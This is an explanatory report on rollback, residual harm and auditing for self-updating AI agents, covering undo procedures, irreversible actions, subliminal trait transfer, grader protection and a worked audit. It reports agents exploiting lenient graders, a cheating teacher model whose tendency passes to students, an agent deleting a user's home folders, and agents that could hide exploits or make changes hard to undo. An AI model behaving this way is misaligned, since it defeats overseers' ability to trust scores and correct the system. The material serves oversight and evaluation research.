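Retries are the usual cause. Take a server that can answer 300 requests a second and normally receives 280, the figures that *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) uses:

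1. A faulty release cuts the server's capacity to 200, so 80 requests join a queue every second.
2. Requests begin to wait longer than the users' programs allow. Those programs give up and send each request again, so 560 now arrive every second, made up of 280 originals and 280 retries.
3. Engineers roll back the release, and capacity returns to 300. But 560 requests still arrive every second, so the queue doesn't shrink. The server spends its time on requests whose senders have stopped waiting, and they try again.

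A rollback after ten seconds would have worked if no request had yet timed out. The queue would have held 800 requests, and the server would have cleared it in 40 seconds, at 20 a second. Once the retries have started, engineers have to reduce the load. If every request is sent twice, they must admit fewer than 150 new requests a second, so they have to turn away nearly half of the users until the queue is empty. They can then let everyone back in, and the server can handle 280 requests a second again.

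Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty releases and undetected bugs. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers reduced load directly in over 55% of cases. The researchers call a system vulnerable if it works normally but a large enough trigger could push it into lasting overload. Companies often run systems in this state because it is efficient. For example, a database that can handle 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90% of them, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle.

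An outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 seems to fit the pattern, although AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* doesn't use the term. A slow automatic process overwrote a new set of network addresses with an old one, and a clean-up process then deleted the old set, which left a major database service with no address. Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 am. But another system then had to renew its claims on a very large number of servers, and the claims expired before it could finish, which created more work. Engineers began to limit incoming requests and restart machines at 4:14 am, but customers couldn't launch new servers normally until 1:50 pm.

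If a release's effects persist after an engineer rolls it back, she may see no improvement, conclude that the release wasn't the cause, and perhaps even put it back.

### Restoring an agent's own settings

A self-updating agent can change settings, tools and files that affect one another. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can write working undo procedures for such changes. In their simplest example, an agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. Afterwards the settings contain only the 60, so the agent has to record the 30 before it makes the change. It also has to record that the setting already existed, because if the setting were new, undoing the change would mean deleting it.

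The researchers gave a model 600 tasks, each calling for a change to a simulated agent harness. They then applied and undid each change from many starting states. To pass the recovery test, the undo procedure had to restore the starting state in at least 19 of 20 cases in each of two hidden sets. Of the 600 changes, 122 did not improve the agent's capability, 281 improved it and passed the recovery test, and 197 improved it but failed the test. A gate based only on capability would have kept all 478 changes that improved it, including the 41% that failed the recovery test.

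Ordinary repair, in which the model got feedback on its errors and up to four attempts to fix the undo procedure, failed for all 197 changes. For most of them, the language in which the model had to write the procedure lacked the necessary commands. It had commands for restoring settings, prompts, tools and routing, but none for putting a list of processing steps back in order or closing a network connection. When the researchers added such commands, a fixed program with full knowledge of the earlier state could undo 191 of the changes, and the model undid 180. The original commands were enough for 48 of the changes, and the model repaired 38 of those once the feedback identified exactly which parts of the state were still wrong.

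These results cover only the simulated state inside the system, not outside services. Sah and colleagues note that irreversible effects need compensation instead.

Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features in 38 agent systems. The feature fully rescued the work in 19 cases, partly rescued it in 54 and failed in 45; the rest were unclear. Rollback fully succeeded in one of 15 cases. One person found that the "revert" command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents, and another lost their own unsaved work along with the agent's bad edit. Most of the reports come from bug trackers, where people have little reason to write about an undo that worked, so the true success rate is probably higher.

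### Removing change 12 of 20

Suppose an agent has made 20 changes before engineers learn that change 12 was harmful. They can restore version 11, but that also discards eight later changes that may be good. They can remove change 12 alone, but the resulting agent has never run, and no gate has scored it.

Suppose change 12 to an agent added a tool for summarising long files. Change 14 told the agent to use the tool on every file. Change 17 halved the amount of text the agent reads at a time, since summaries are short. Change 19 retrained the weights on tasks that the agent had solved with the tool. If engineers remove the tool, the instruction from change 14 will produce an error that they notice at once. Change 17 causes a worse problem, because the agent may read only the first half of a long file without any error message. The retrained weights also keep whatever they learned from the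 summaries.

The gain in the record doesn't predict what the removal will cost. If S(n) is the score of version n, change 12 added

S(12) − S(11),

which might be three points. Removing it now costs

S(20) − S(20 without change 12),

which might be nine points if later changes rely on the tool, or nothing if they have made it redundant.

Testing every combination of the eight later changes would mean scoring 2⁸ = 256 versions. Starting from version 11 and putting changes 13 to 20 through the gate again, one at a time, takes only eight decisions. That still leaves out proposals that the gate rejected while the tool was in place but might have accepted without it.

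Sah and colleagues made two changes to an agent, then tried to undo only the first. Restoring a complete saved copy failed in all 300 tasks because it erased the second change too. Restoring only what the first change had touched worked in all 300 when the second affected a different part of the agent, but in only 159 when both affected the same part. Undo procedures written by the model did worse, with 243 and 131 successes respectively. An agent with eight later changes has many more chances for one of them to overlap with the change being undone.

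### Messages, payments and deletions

An agent's actions can also have effects outside the agent, which restoring an earlier copy of it does not undo. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed letting agents act first and having people check the results, provided that somebody can undo the action or the possible damage is limited. Their program uses version control for files. For databases, it can hold a change open until the user confirms it, which guarantees a clean undo but may make other users wait. It can also ask the language model to write a command that reverses the change, which avoids the wait but isn't guaranteed to work.

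GoEX can save a copy of an email before an agent deletes it, and can delete a message that an agent has sent on Slack. But it can't recall a sent email, so for such actions it relies on what Patil and colleagues call damage confinement. For example, a user might let the agent read email but not send it, or order pizza but not use the bank account.

Deleting the Slack message doesn't make people forget it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration:

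- there is a full record of the earlier state;
- whoever is undoing the action can write that state back without anyone else's help;
- nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

Draft ratings of 536 tools that agents can use put 115 of them in the least reversible class. That share is uncertain because Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI help and agreed with only 75. When he disagreed, he usually judged the tool's effects harder to undo.

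Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause it to repeat an effect. If an agent pays an invoice and engineers then restore its state from before the payment, it has no memory of paying and may pay again. An agent that gets no reply to a payment request can also pay twice if it retries. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends waiting for evidence from the payment service about whether the first request went through. Researchers have given such problems little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback.

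When an action can't be undone, a second action may make up for it. *POLAR* (2026) traces this approach in current agents to the saga, a method Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating step. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but then can't get a visa, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The compensating step can fail, and as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out, it may not reverse every consequence. A refund doesn't cover the overdraft fee the customer paid in the meantime. Hapuarachchi found that none of 38 agent systems in practical use offered compensating steps for an agent's outside actions, although several research prototypes did.

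### Copies and successors

A company that publishes a model's weights can take the file down, but it can't delete the copies that people have downloaded. If the company runs the model only on its own servers, it can withdraw every copy, but the model's outputs remain. Those outputs may be used to train its successors. GPT-5.5, for example, learned to mention goblins from data that earlier models had written.

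OpenAI could search its data for the word "goblin", but a model can also pass on a trait through data unrelated to it, as Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025. They called this subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the preference passed between models built on the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

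Dubiński and colleagues then tried more worrying traits. They made a Qwen teacher cheat in a chess task, for instance by overwriting the board position, and trained students on number sequences it had written. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating tendency. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word or number, which carry more information than the text alone.

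In another experiment, a teacher model that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions in ordinary text. Training a student model on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. But text alone failed to pass on a harder skill, and no student matched its teacher.

Retraining an agent on its own work resembles these experiments because the teacher and the student share a base model. In the invented history, engineers could remove every task with visibly copied code from the training data for change 6 and retrain, and the retrained agent might still learn some of the tendency to copy. This is only a possibility, since none of the experiments involved a rollback. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) also cites a finding that inherited traits can disappear when the system prompt differs between training and testing.

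A faulty judge could leave a trace in the same way. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own answers still picked up a judge model's hidden preference through the judge's scores. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the student, which is one reason to choose a judge from another family. If the judge and the agent share a base model, replacing the judge may not remove its influence on an agent already trained on its scores.

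### People who have changed their habits

People adapt to a bad version, and some of them leave. *Carryover bias*, a guide from the A/B testing software company GrowthBook, gives an example in which version B has a bug that drives users away. The company running the test fixes the bug and restarts the test with the same people in the same groups. Each group gains 100 new users, but 50 of A's earlier users return, compared with only 10 of B's.

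Suppose the two versions are now equally good, and that 20% of returning users buy something but only 5% of new ones do. Group A has 15 buyers among 150 people, or 10%. Group B has 7 among 110, or 6.4%. Version B looks much worse because a bug, since fixed, drove away users who would have returned. Kohavi and colleagues, who described the Bing bug that raised revenue, also discuss such carryover effects. Randomly reassigning everyone to new groups makes the comparison fair but doesn't bring back the users who left.

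### How much of the effect remains?

A simple measure of the residual effect compares some outcome, such as complaints, before the change, during it and after the rollback:

residual effect = (after rollback − before) / (during − before).

If complaints go from 2.0 per thousand customers to 5.0 and back to 3.2, the residual effect is

(3.2 − 2.0) / (5.0 − 2.0) = 1.2/3.0 = 40%.

A result of 0% means the outcome is back where it began, and 100% means the rollback hasn't helped. The result can exceed 100% if the outcome keeps getting worse.

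The measure needs a lot of data. If each of the three figures comes from 10,000 customers, there were 20, 50 and 32 complaints, and the typical error in the 40% estimate is about 23 percentage points. With 100,000 customers, the error falls to about seven points.

A simple before-and-after comparison can mistake an unrelated trend for a lasting effect of the change. Suppose that affected customers had 2.0 complaints per thousand before the change, 5.0 under the bad version, and 3.2 after the rollback, while customers who never received the change had 2.0, 2.2, and 2.6 over the same periods. The excess among affected customers rose from zero to 2.8 and then fell to 0.6, so the residual effect is 0.6/2.8, or 21%. This figure also depends on when complaints are measured, because the effect may fade over a month.

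People can still be suffering when the residual effect on the complaint rate is 0%. When an agent stops making wrong payments, its error rate returns to normal, but the affected customers still don't have their money. For harms that add up, engineers should count the unresolved cases.

### How residual effects mislead a diagnosis

Engineers often judge a change by comparing the bad version with the restored one. In the example, complaints fell from 5.0 to 3.2 per thousand after the rollback, so the change seems to have added 1.8 when it actually added 3.0. If a fraction r of the effect remains after the rollback, the comparison shows only (1 − r) of the harm. The old version also looks worse than it was, with 3.2 complaints per thousand instead of 2.0.

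If the residual effect then fades, complaints will fall without any further change, and whichever update the gate adopts next may get the credit.

Running the old and new versions side by side is safer, but a shared memory can spoil the comparison, as a shared database can in a canary release. *The Agent A/B Test Whose Variants Quietly Shared Long-Term Memory* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, describes two versions of an agent that read and wrote the same memory. The new version's task completion rate was four points higher in the test, but the gain gradually disappeared after launch. The post is only an illustration of the problem, which is that a control group that reads the new version's memories is partly testing the new version.

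The same problem can hide a conflicting reversal. Suppose that engineers want to know whether the 4.5-point gain from change 4 in the invented history was real. They delete the stored fixes from the agent as it was after change 6, and the score drops by only one point. They may decide that the original gain was mostly luck. But the weights may have learned the same copying in change 6, so the agent can now do it without the stored fixes. The engineers would then have dismissed a real gain that came with a real harm, and missed the evidence against the objective. If customers keep finding other people's code in their work, the engineers may also wrongly conclude that the memory wasn't the source. A retest of change 4 avoids both errors only if engineers restore each version's weights and memory as well as its code.

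A reader who saw change 4 listed as undone would assume that the later scores belonged to an agent without it.

### Prevention or compensation

Easy rollback is a good reason to try changes quickly when little harm would remain. For other changes, a review beforehand may be worth the delay. Suppose that an action has a probability p of being a mistake, that the mistake would do harm H if nobody undid it, and that a share r of the harm would remain after a rollback. A review that always catches the mistake is worth its cost C if

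p × r × H > C.

If a change has a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 mistake, the expected loss is $5 if 5% of the harm would remain after a rollback, and $100 if all of it would. A $20 review is worth its cost only in the second case.

Compensation works for harms that money or extra work can fix, such as a wrong payment or a cancelled booking, if the company can identify the people affected. It doesn't work for leaks of private information, published weights or serious injuries such as the Bristol patients' loss of sight. Deletions fall in between, because the loss is minor if the agent saved a copy first and permanent if it didn't.

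Prevention also has drawbacks. Waghmare and Sufi replayed the records of 1,209 ordinary agent tasks and found that their rules would have required a person's approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per task. People who get that many requests may stop reading them. Hapuarachchi describes a user of Google's Gemini CLI who clicked "allow always" when a software installation got stuck, and then watched the agent delete their home folders.

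A self-update that gives an agent a tool for sending email may be a single line of code. Engineers can remove that line in seconds, but doing so won't recall emails the agent has already sent. The gate that reviews self-updates should therefore consider what a change allows the agent to do, as well as how easily engineers could remove it. The gate could first run the new version with a test mailbox that delivers nothing.

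## What should be recorded and tested so that a history can serve as evidence?

Some of the gaps in the histories so far would have been easy to fill, such as the missing retest of change 4 in the first invented history. Engineers can avoid such gaps by recording more when they make each change and by running some tests that the updating system doesn't control.

### What each entry needs

A fuller entry for change 4, the memory of past fixes, might look like this:

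| What to record | Example for change 4 | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact change | The new code, plus the memory and weights before and after | Restore and retest both versions |
| Predicted effect | More tasks solved in familiar projects, no difference in new ones | Check whether the gain came about as expected |
| Evidence at the decision | Raw output for all 200 tasks, and the number of other changes tried | Allow for luck, and rescore if the grader was faulty |
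| Who or what decided | The version of the gate and grader, and anyone who approved the change | See when the standard changed |
| Outside measures | Complaints per thousand customers, with dates | Compare the score with other evidence |
| Reason for reversal | Code from other projects in customers' work | Tell it apart from a budget cut or a drill |
| What nobody could restore | Code already delivered, and habits the weights learned in change 6 | Allow for residual effects in later scores |

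A prediction is useful only if somebody writes it down before seeing the result. After Change 4, the agent solved nine more of the 200 tasks. If most of those came from projects the agent had never seen, the prediction was wrong, and somebody should find out how the agent solved them.

A blank entry under outside measures could mean that nothing got worse or that nobody looked. The entry should list what people checked, even if they found no decline.

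Rejected changes need the same record, so that readers can count them and look for anything they have in common. If the grader turns out to be faulty, some of them may be worth reconsidering.

### Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own scores can also make the record of those scores unreliable. *Infinity Machine* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent designed to prevent this. The agent works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding smaller quantum circuits, and can propose changes to itself.

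The agent may edit its prompts, tools, skills and a "playbook" of lessons. It can't edit the scoring programs, hidden test data, archive of past versions, spending limits or the gate. The protected part of the system records the agent's tool calls directly, so the log doesn't depend on the agent's account.

The part of the system that proposes self-updates submits each one with a statement of the evidence for it, the cause of the problem and the tasks it should fix. The gate rejects an update if the score falls by more than 0.03 on either of two sets of tasks, or if the agent costs more than 1.5 times as much to run. A person reviews any gain of more than 0.3, which is sensible because a jump that large may come from a fault in the scoring.

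This gate evaluated only one self-update, which added four lessons to the playbook, including advice to try certain ideas for 60 seconds before spending much on them. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on one set of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the other, but the agent cost 2.02 times as much to run, so the gate rejected the update. The gain in score was small enough to be noise. Someone reading a log that recorded only the decision might conclude that the lessons had made the agent worse at its tasks.

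### Rescoring old results

Protecting the scoring programs from edits didn't make them correct. Agents exploited lenient ones four times while working on research problems. One task was to build the smallest possible transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that could add two 10-digit numbers. One agent's transformer had five parameters by a stricter count, but the scoring program counted only one because the agent had written the other four into its code as constants.

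Of 104 recorded attempts, 39 scored higher than the solution they started from. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan later fixed several graders and reported that a faulty grader accounted for some or all of the gain in eight of the 39. Engineers should therefore be able to rescore old results after fixing a grader. These attempts were solutions to research problems, not self-updates, so they don't show how often a self-update's gain comes from a faulty grader.

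Engineers rescore a change by applying the corrected grader to the saved output of the versions before and after it. The Infinity Machine stores the raw output of its checking programs and calculates scores from it when needed, so correcting the scoring scale doesn't require another run. Rescoring works only if the stored output contains what the new grader needs. For example, a grader that checks whether an agent asked permission before deleting a file needs more than a list of solved tasks, such as a full transcript.

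Sometimes the scoring scale is wrong. In one run, an agent wrote the scoring rule for a search for sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. Fewer comparisons are better, but the agent's rule gave higher scores to networks with more. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. Three separate checks failed to detect the mistake. It did no harm because no agent found a valid network with 179 comparisons.

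Engineers can catch this kind of mistake by giving the grader pairs of results that people have already ranked. For a coding agent, they might submit two programs that both pass the visible tests, but one has a known fault. If both get the same score, the grader can't detect that fault. This tests the measured objective directly, without a rollback history.

The agents' notes are also worth keeping. In two of the four cases of exploitation, the agents had described what they were doing before the operator noticed it in the scores. But an agent could hide an exploit by leaving it out of its notes.

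### Changes that say when they should fail

*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes falsification-gated self-evolution, in which an agent treats each lesson it draws from experience as a hypothesis to test before storing it. Each lesson must specify when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what effect to expect and which program will check the result. For example, a lesson might apply when a user requests a round-trip flight with given dates. The agent should then select "round trip" and enter both dates before searching, and a program checks the booking database.

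The system tries the lesson temporarily on three sets of cases. By default, it uses eight cases where the lesson should help, 16 chosen to break it and 16 that the agent already handles. A case meant to break the flight lesson might be a similar request for a one-way ticket. The system keeps the lesson if it raises the average score by at least three points where it should help, fails in no more than 5% of the cases meant to break it, and lowers the average score by no more than one point in the cases the agent already handled. If the failures have something in common, the system can narrow the lesson's scope once and test it again.

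One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so a lesson has to pass all 16 cases meant to break it. Even then, its true failure rate could be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 17%

at the usual 95% confidence level.

In one run, the system kept 104 of 380 lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped enough on the first set but failed, on average, in 22.8% of the cases meant to break them. A gate based only on the gain would have kept those too. When the researchers removed the cases meant to break a lesson, the share of harmful updates among those kept rose from 3.6% to 10.6%.

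Tang and colleagues warn that cases used to refine a lesson can't also certify it, so the final test needs new cases. Their statistical guarantee also covers only cases like those in the test. More fundamentally, they evaluate the lessons with the benchmarks' own checking programs, so a harm that those programs don't detect would still get through.

The method could reveal a wrong objective if other people wrote the cases and judged them by a separate standard. For example, change 5 told the agent to finish once the visible tests passed. Its entry could have included a prediction that timeouts would fall and faults would not increase. People could then have given the agent tasks in which the visible tests passed but a known fault remained. If the agent stopped without finding the fault, the prediction would have failed.

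### Four tests outside the gate

Engineers can withhold an outside measure from the updating system. For example, reviewers might check a random sample of finished work for faults that the visible tests miss, without knowing which version produced it. If the system's score rises while the reviewers find more faults, the score may have diverged from the goal. Even reversing a change because of the reviews gives the system some information about them, so it is better to use them only for occasional audits and change the sample each time.

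Engineers can measure the combined effect of many changes by leaving some users or tasks on an old version, like the long-term holdouts in product experiments. Suppose that 20 changes each add 0.1 complaints per thousand customers, starting from 2.0. With 50,000 customers in each group, one change would raise expected complaints from 100 to 105, which is far too small a difference to detect, but all 20 would raise them to 200, which is easy to detect. Engineers can also run a saved version of an agent on copies of current tasks without sending its answers to anyone, although that won't show how customers would react.

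Reversing randomly chosen changes provides evidence about the ones that nobody has complained about. Engineers randomly select kept changes that are safe to undo, remove each one for a random half of the tasks or users, and compare both the score and an outside measure between the two halves. This comparison measures each change's current effect, which may differ from its effect when it was adopted. If ten such reversals reveal no change that raises the score while doing harm, such changes probably make up less than 26% of those that were safe to undo, provided that the tests would have detected the harm.

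The other tests depend on restoring old versions, and a restore drill checks that this works. Engineers rebuild a saved version in isolation and rerun tasks whose results are in the log. If a version that once scored 69% now scores 62% on the same tasks, the save may have missed part of its memory, or the grader may have changed. Engineers need to find the cause before they use that version in a comparison. The log should mark each restore done for a drill as a drill.

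### A precedent in medical devices

Under a predetermined change control plan, a company can update a medical AI device authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) without applying again each time. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance for AI, recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact.

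Under FDA's earlier edition (2024), the company sets the criteria for accepting each change before making it, and FDA reviews those criteria along with the device. A significant change that isn't in the plan, or that fails its criteria, will probably need a new application. Most changes to the plan itself will probably need one too, so a company can't quietly lower the standard after a disappointing result.

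International regulators agreed on similar principles in August 2026. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) says companies should explain how they will record failed tests and keep failed changes out of use. It also suggests comparing each change separately with the unmodified device and, where possible, describing the combined effect of all the changes.

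These plans are useful here mainly because someone outside the company reviews the measured objective before the updates begin. IMDRF wants the criteria to be clinically meaningful as well as statistically sound. The regulator can still approve a poor measure, but it has to consider whether the measure suits the device's purpose.

The approach would be harder to apply to a self-updating agent because FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes within the device's intended use, and an agent may propose changes that nobody expected. A plan for an agent could list the kinds of change the agent may make by itself and require review of the rest. FDA is willing to consider automatic updates and suggests setting clear boundaries for them. It is still developing its approach to newer systems, and in August 2026 FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor medical devices that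 use generative AI.

### Objections

Testing changes costs much more than keeping a record of them. Tang and colleagues' default settings use 40 cases per lesson, so testing 380 lessons with and without each change could take about 30,000 runs. Testing the Infinity Machine's single gated update took 57 minutes and cost $8.22, compared with about $171 of model use for all 14 of its original research problems. Human reviewers would often cost more. As for the record, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 40 copies need 5.6 terabytes. A company can save everything and keep the expensive tests for changes that could do serious or lasting harm.

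Randomly reversing changes can hurt people by removing something that helps them. Engineers should exclude security fixes, changes to stored data and any other change that would be dangerous to reverse, and should test on copies of tasks instead of live users where they can. They should also stop a test early if it is clearly doing harm. Each exclusion narrows the conclusion, because the results don't cover the excluded changes.

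A detailed record may contain customers' data, trade secrets or descriptions of security flaws. FDA partly handles this by reviewing the whole plan but leaving trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the public summary. An independent auditor could similarly review an agent's full history. When the company writes an entry, it could also publish a hash, which is a short code computed from the entry's contents. If somebody later altered the entry, the hash would no longer match. Publishing the hash wouldn't reveal the contents, but it also wouldn't show that the entry was true in the first place.

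A low reversal rate can become a target. Suppose a team reverses eight of every 100 kept changes, and its managers ask for fewer than four. The team could propose better changes, but it could also leave harmful ones in place, or repair five of the eight with new updates and report a rate of 3%. An agent under the same pressure might benefit from making its changes difficult to undo. The rate would fall in every case, so it would no longer show whether the changes had improved. Companies should avoid rewarding a low rate and count later repairs as well as reversals. Random reversals are harder to manipulate because the team doesn't choose which changes to test.

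### An audit of 40 changes

Suppose auditors receive the history of another imaginary coding agent, which has proposed 40 changes to itself. Its score is the share of tasks whose visible tests pass. Before the audit, the designers decide that a hidden fault, meaning a serious one that those tests miss, is as bad as losing five solved tasks.

The log contains 23 entries marked "revert". The auditors find that 14 are rejections, eight are reversals and one is a drill, after which engineers put the change back. So 26 changes passed the gate, and 18 are still in use. Two of those 18 no longer show a gain when the auditors rescore the saved output, because an early version of the grader accepted empty files.

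The auditors then look into the eight reversals, and retest the changes on 1,000 fresh tasks where they can:

| Finding | Number of reversals |
|---|---|
| The gain disappeared | 2 |
| The change lowered the score | 1 |
| The gain held up, but an outside measure had worsened | 3 |
| The company had cut its budget | 1 |
| No retest was possible because nobody had saved the memory | 1 |

Two of the three conflicting reversals followed the same incident, so the auditors count them as one. That leaves five events relevant to the objective, two of them conflicting. The reversals alone don't settle whether the objective is wrong. With a 10% prior and the likelihood ratio used earlier, the probability that it is wrong rises to 35% if the ordinary rate of conflict is 10%, but only to 16% if that rate is 20%.

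Four of the 14 rejected updates would have made the agent test its work further before finishing, and all four lost points because tasks ran out of time. The score may therefore be rewarding the agent for stopping too early. The auditors decide to test this on new data.

They restore the first version of the agent and confirm that it still solves 122 of the 200 original test tasks, as the log recorded. On 1,000 fresh tasks, it solves 61% and the current version solves 74%. Reviewers then examine 400 tasks that both versions solved, without knowing which version produced which solution. They find hidden faults in 24 of the first version's solutions (6%) and 44 of the current version's (11%). In 28 tasks only the current version's solution has a fault, and in eight only the first version's does. If the two versions were equally prone to faults, a split at least this unfavorable to the current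 version would occur less than once in 1,000 audits.

Assume that the fault rates are the same for all the tasks each version solves. By the designers' standard, the value of 100 attempted tasks is then

first version: 61 − 5 × (61 × 0.06) ≈ 43

current version: 74 − 5 × (74 × 0.11) ≈ 33.

The score has risen by 13 points while the value has fallen by about ten. But the 95% interval for the increase in the fault rate runs from about two to eight points. If the first version's 6% is accurate, the current version's value could be from 23 to 44, so the updates may have done no harm overall.

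To find out which of the 18 changes contribute to hidden faults, the auditors set aside four as unsafe or impossible to remove separately and choose six of the other 14 at random. Removing five of these has no clear effect on hidden faults. The sixth, change 23, is an instruction to stop once the visible tests pass. On 1,000 fresh tasks, the agent solves 50 only with this instruction and 19 only without it, a real gain of 3.1 points. Among 400 tasks it solves both with and without the instruction, 17 have a hidden fault only with it and three only without it. The instruction therefore adds about 2.6 hidden faults per 100 attempted tasks, which the designers consider as bad as losing 13 solved tasks. Even at the low end of the 95% interval, the added faults are as bad as losing about five solved tasks per 100, which is more than the 3.1 the instruction gains.

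The auditors conclude that the score is very probably misspecified, because change 23 raised it while making the agent worse by a standard that the designers had set beforehand. They are less sure that the updates as a whole did harm. They found one harmful change in a random sample of six, so between one and seven of the 14 eligible changes could have the same fault, or more if the reviews missed some. They haven't tested the four excluded changes or looked for other harms, such as leaks of customers' code. Their conclusion about the score also depends on the designers having considered a hidden fault at least as serious as the loss of about 1.2 solved tasks, since change 23 would otherwise count as an improvement.
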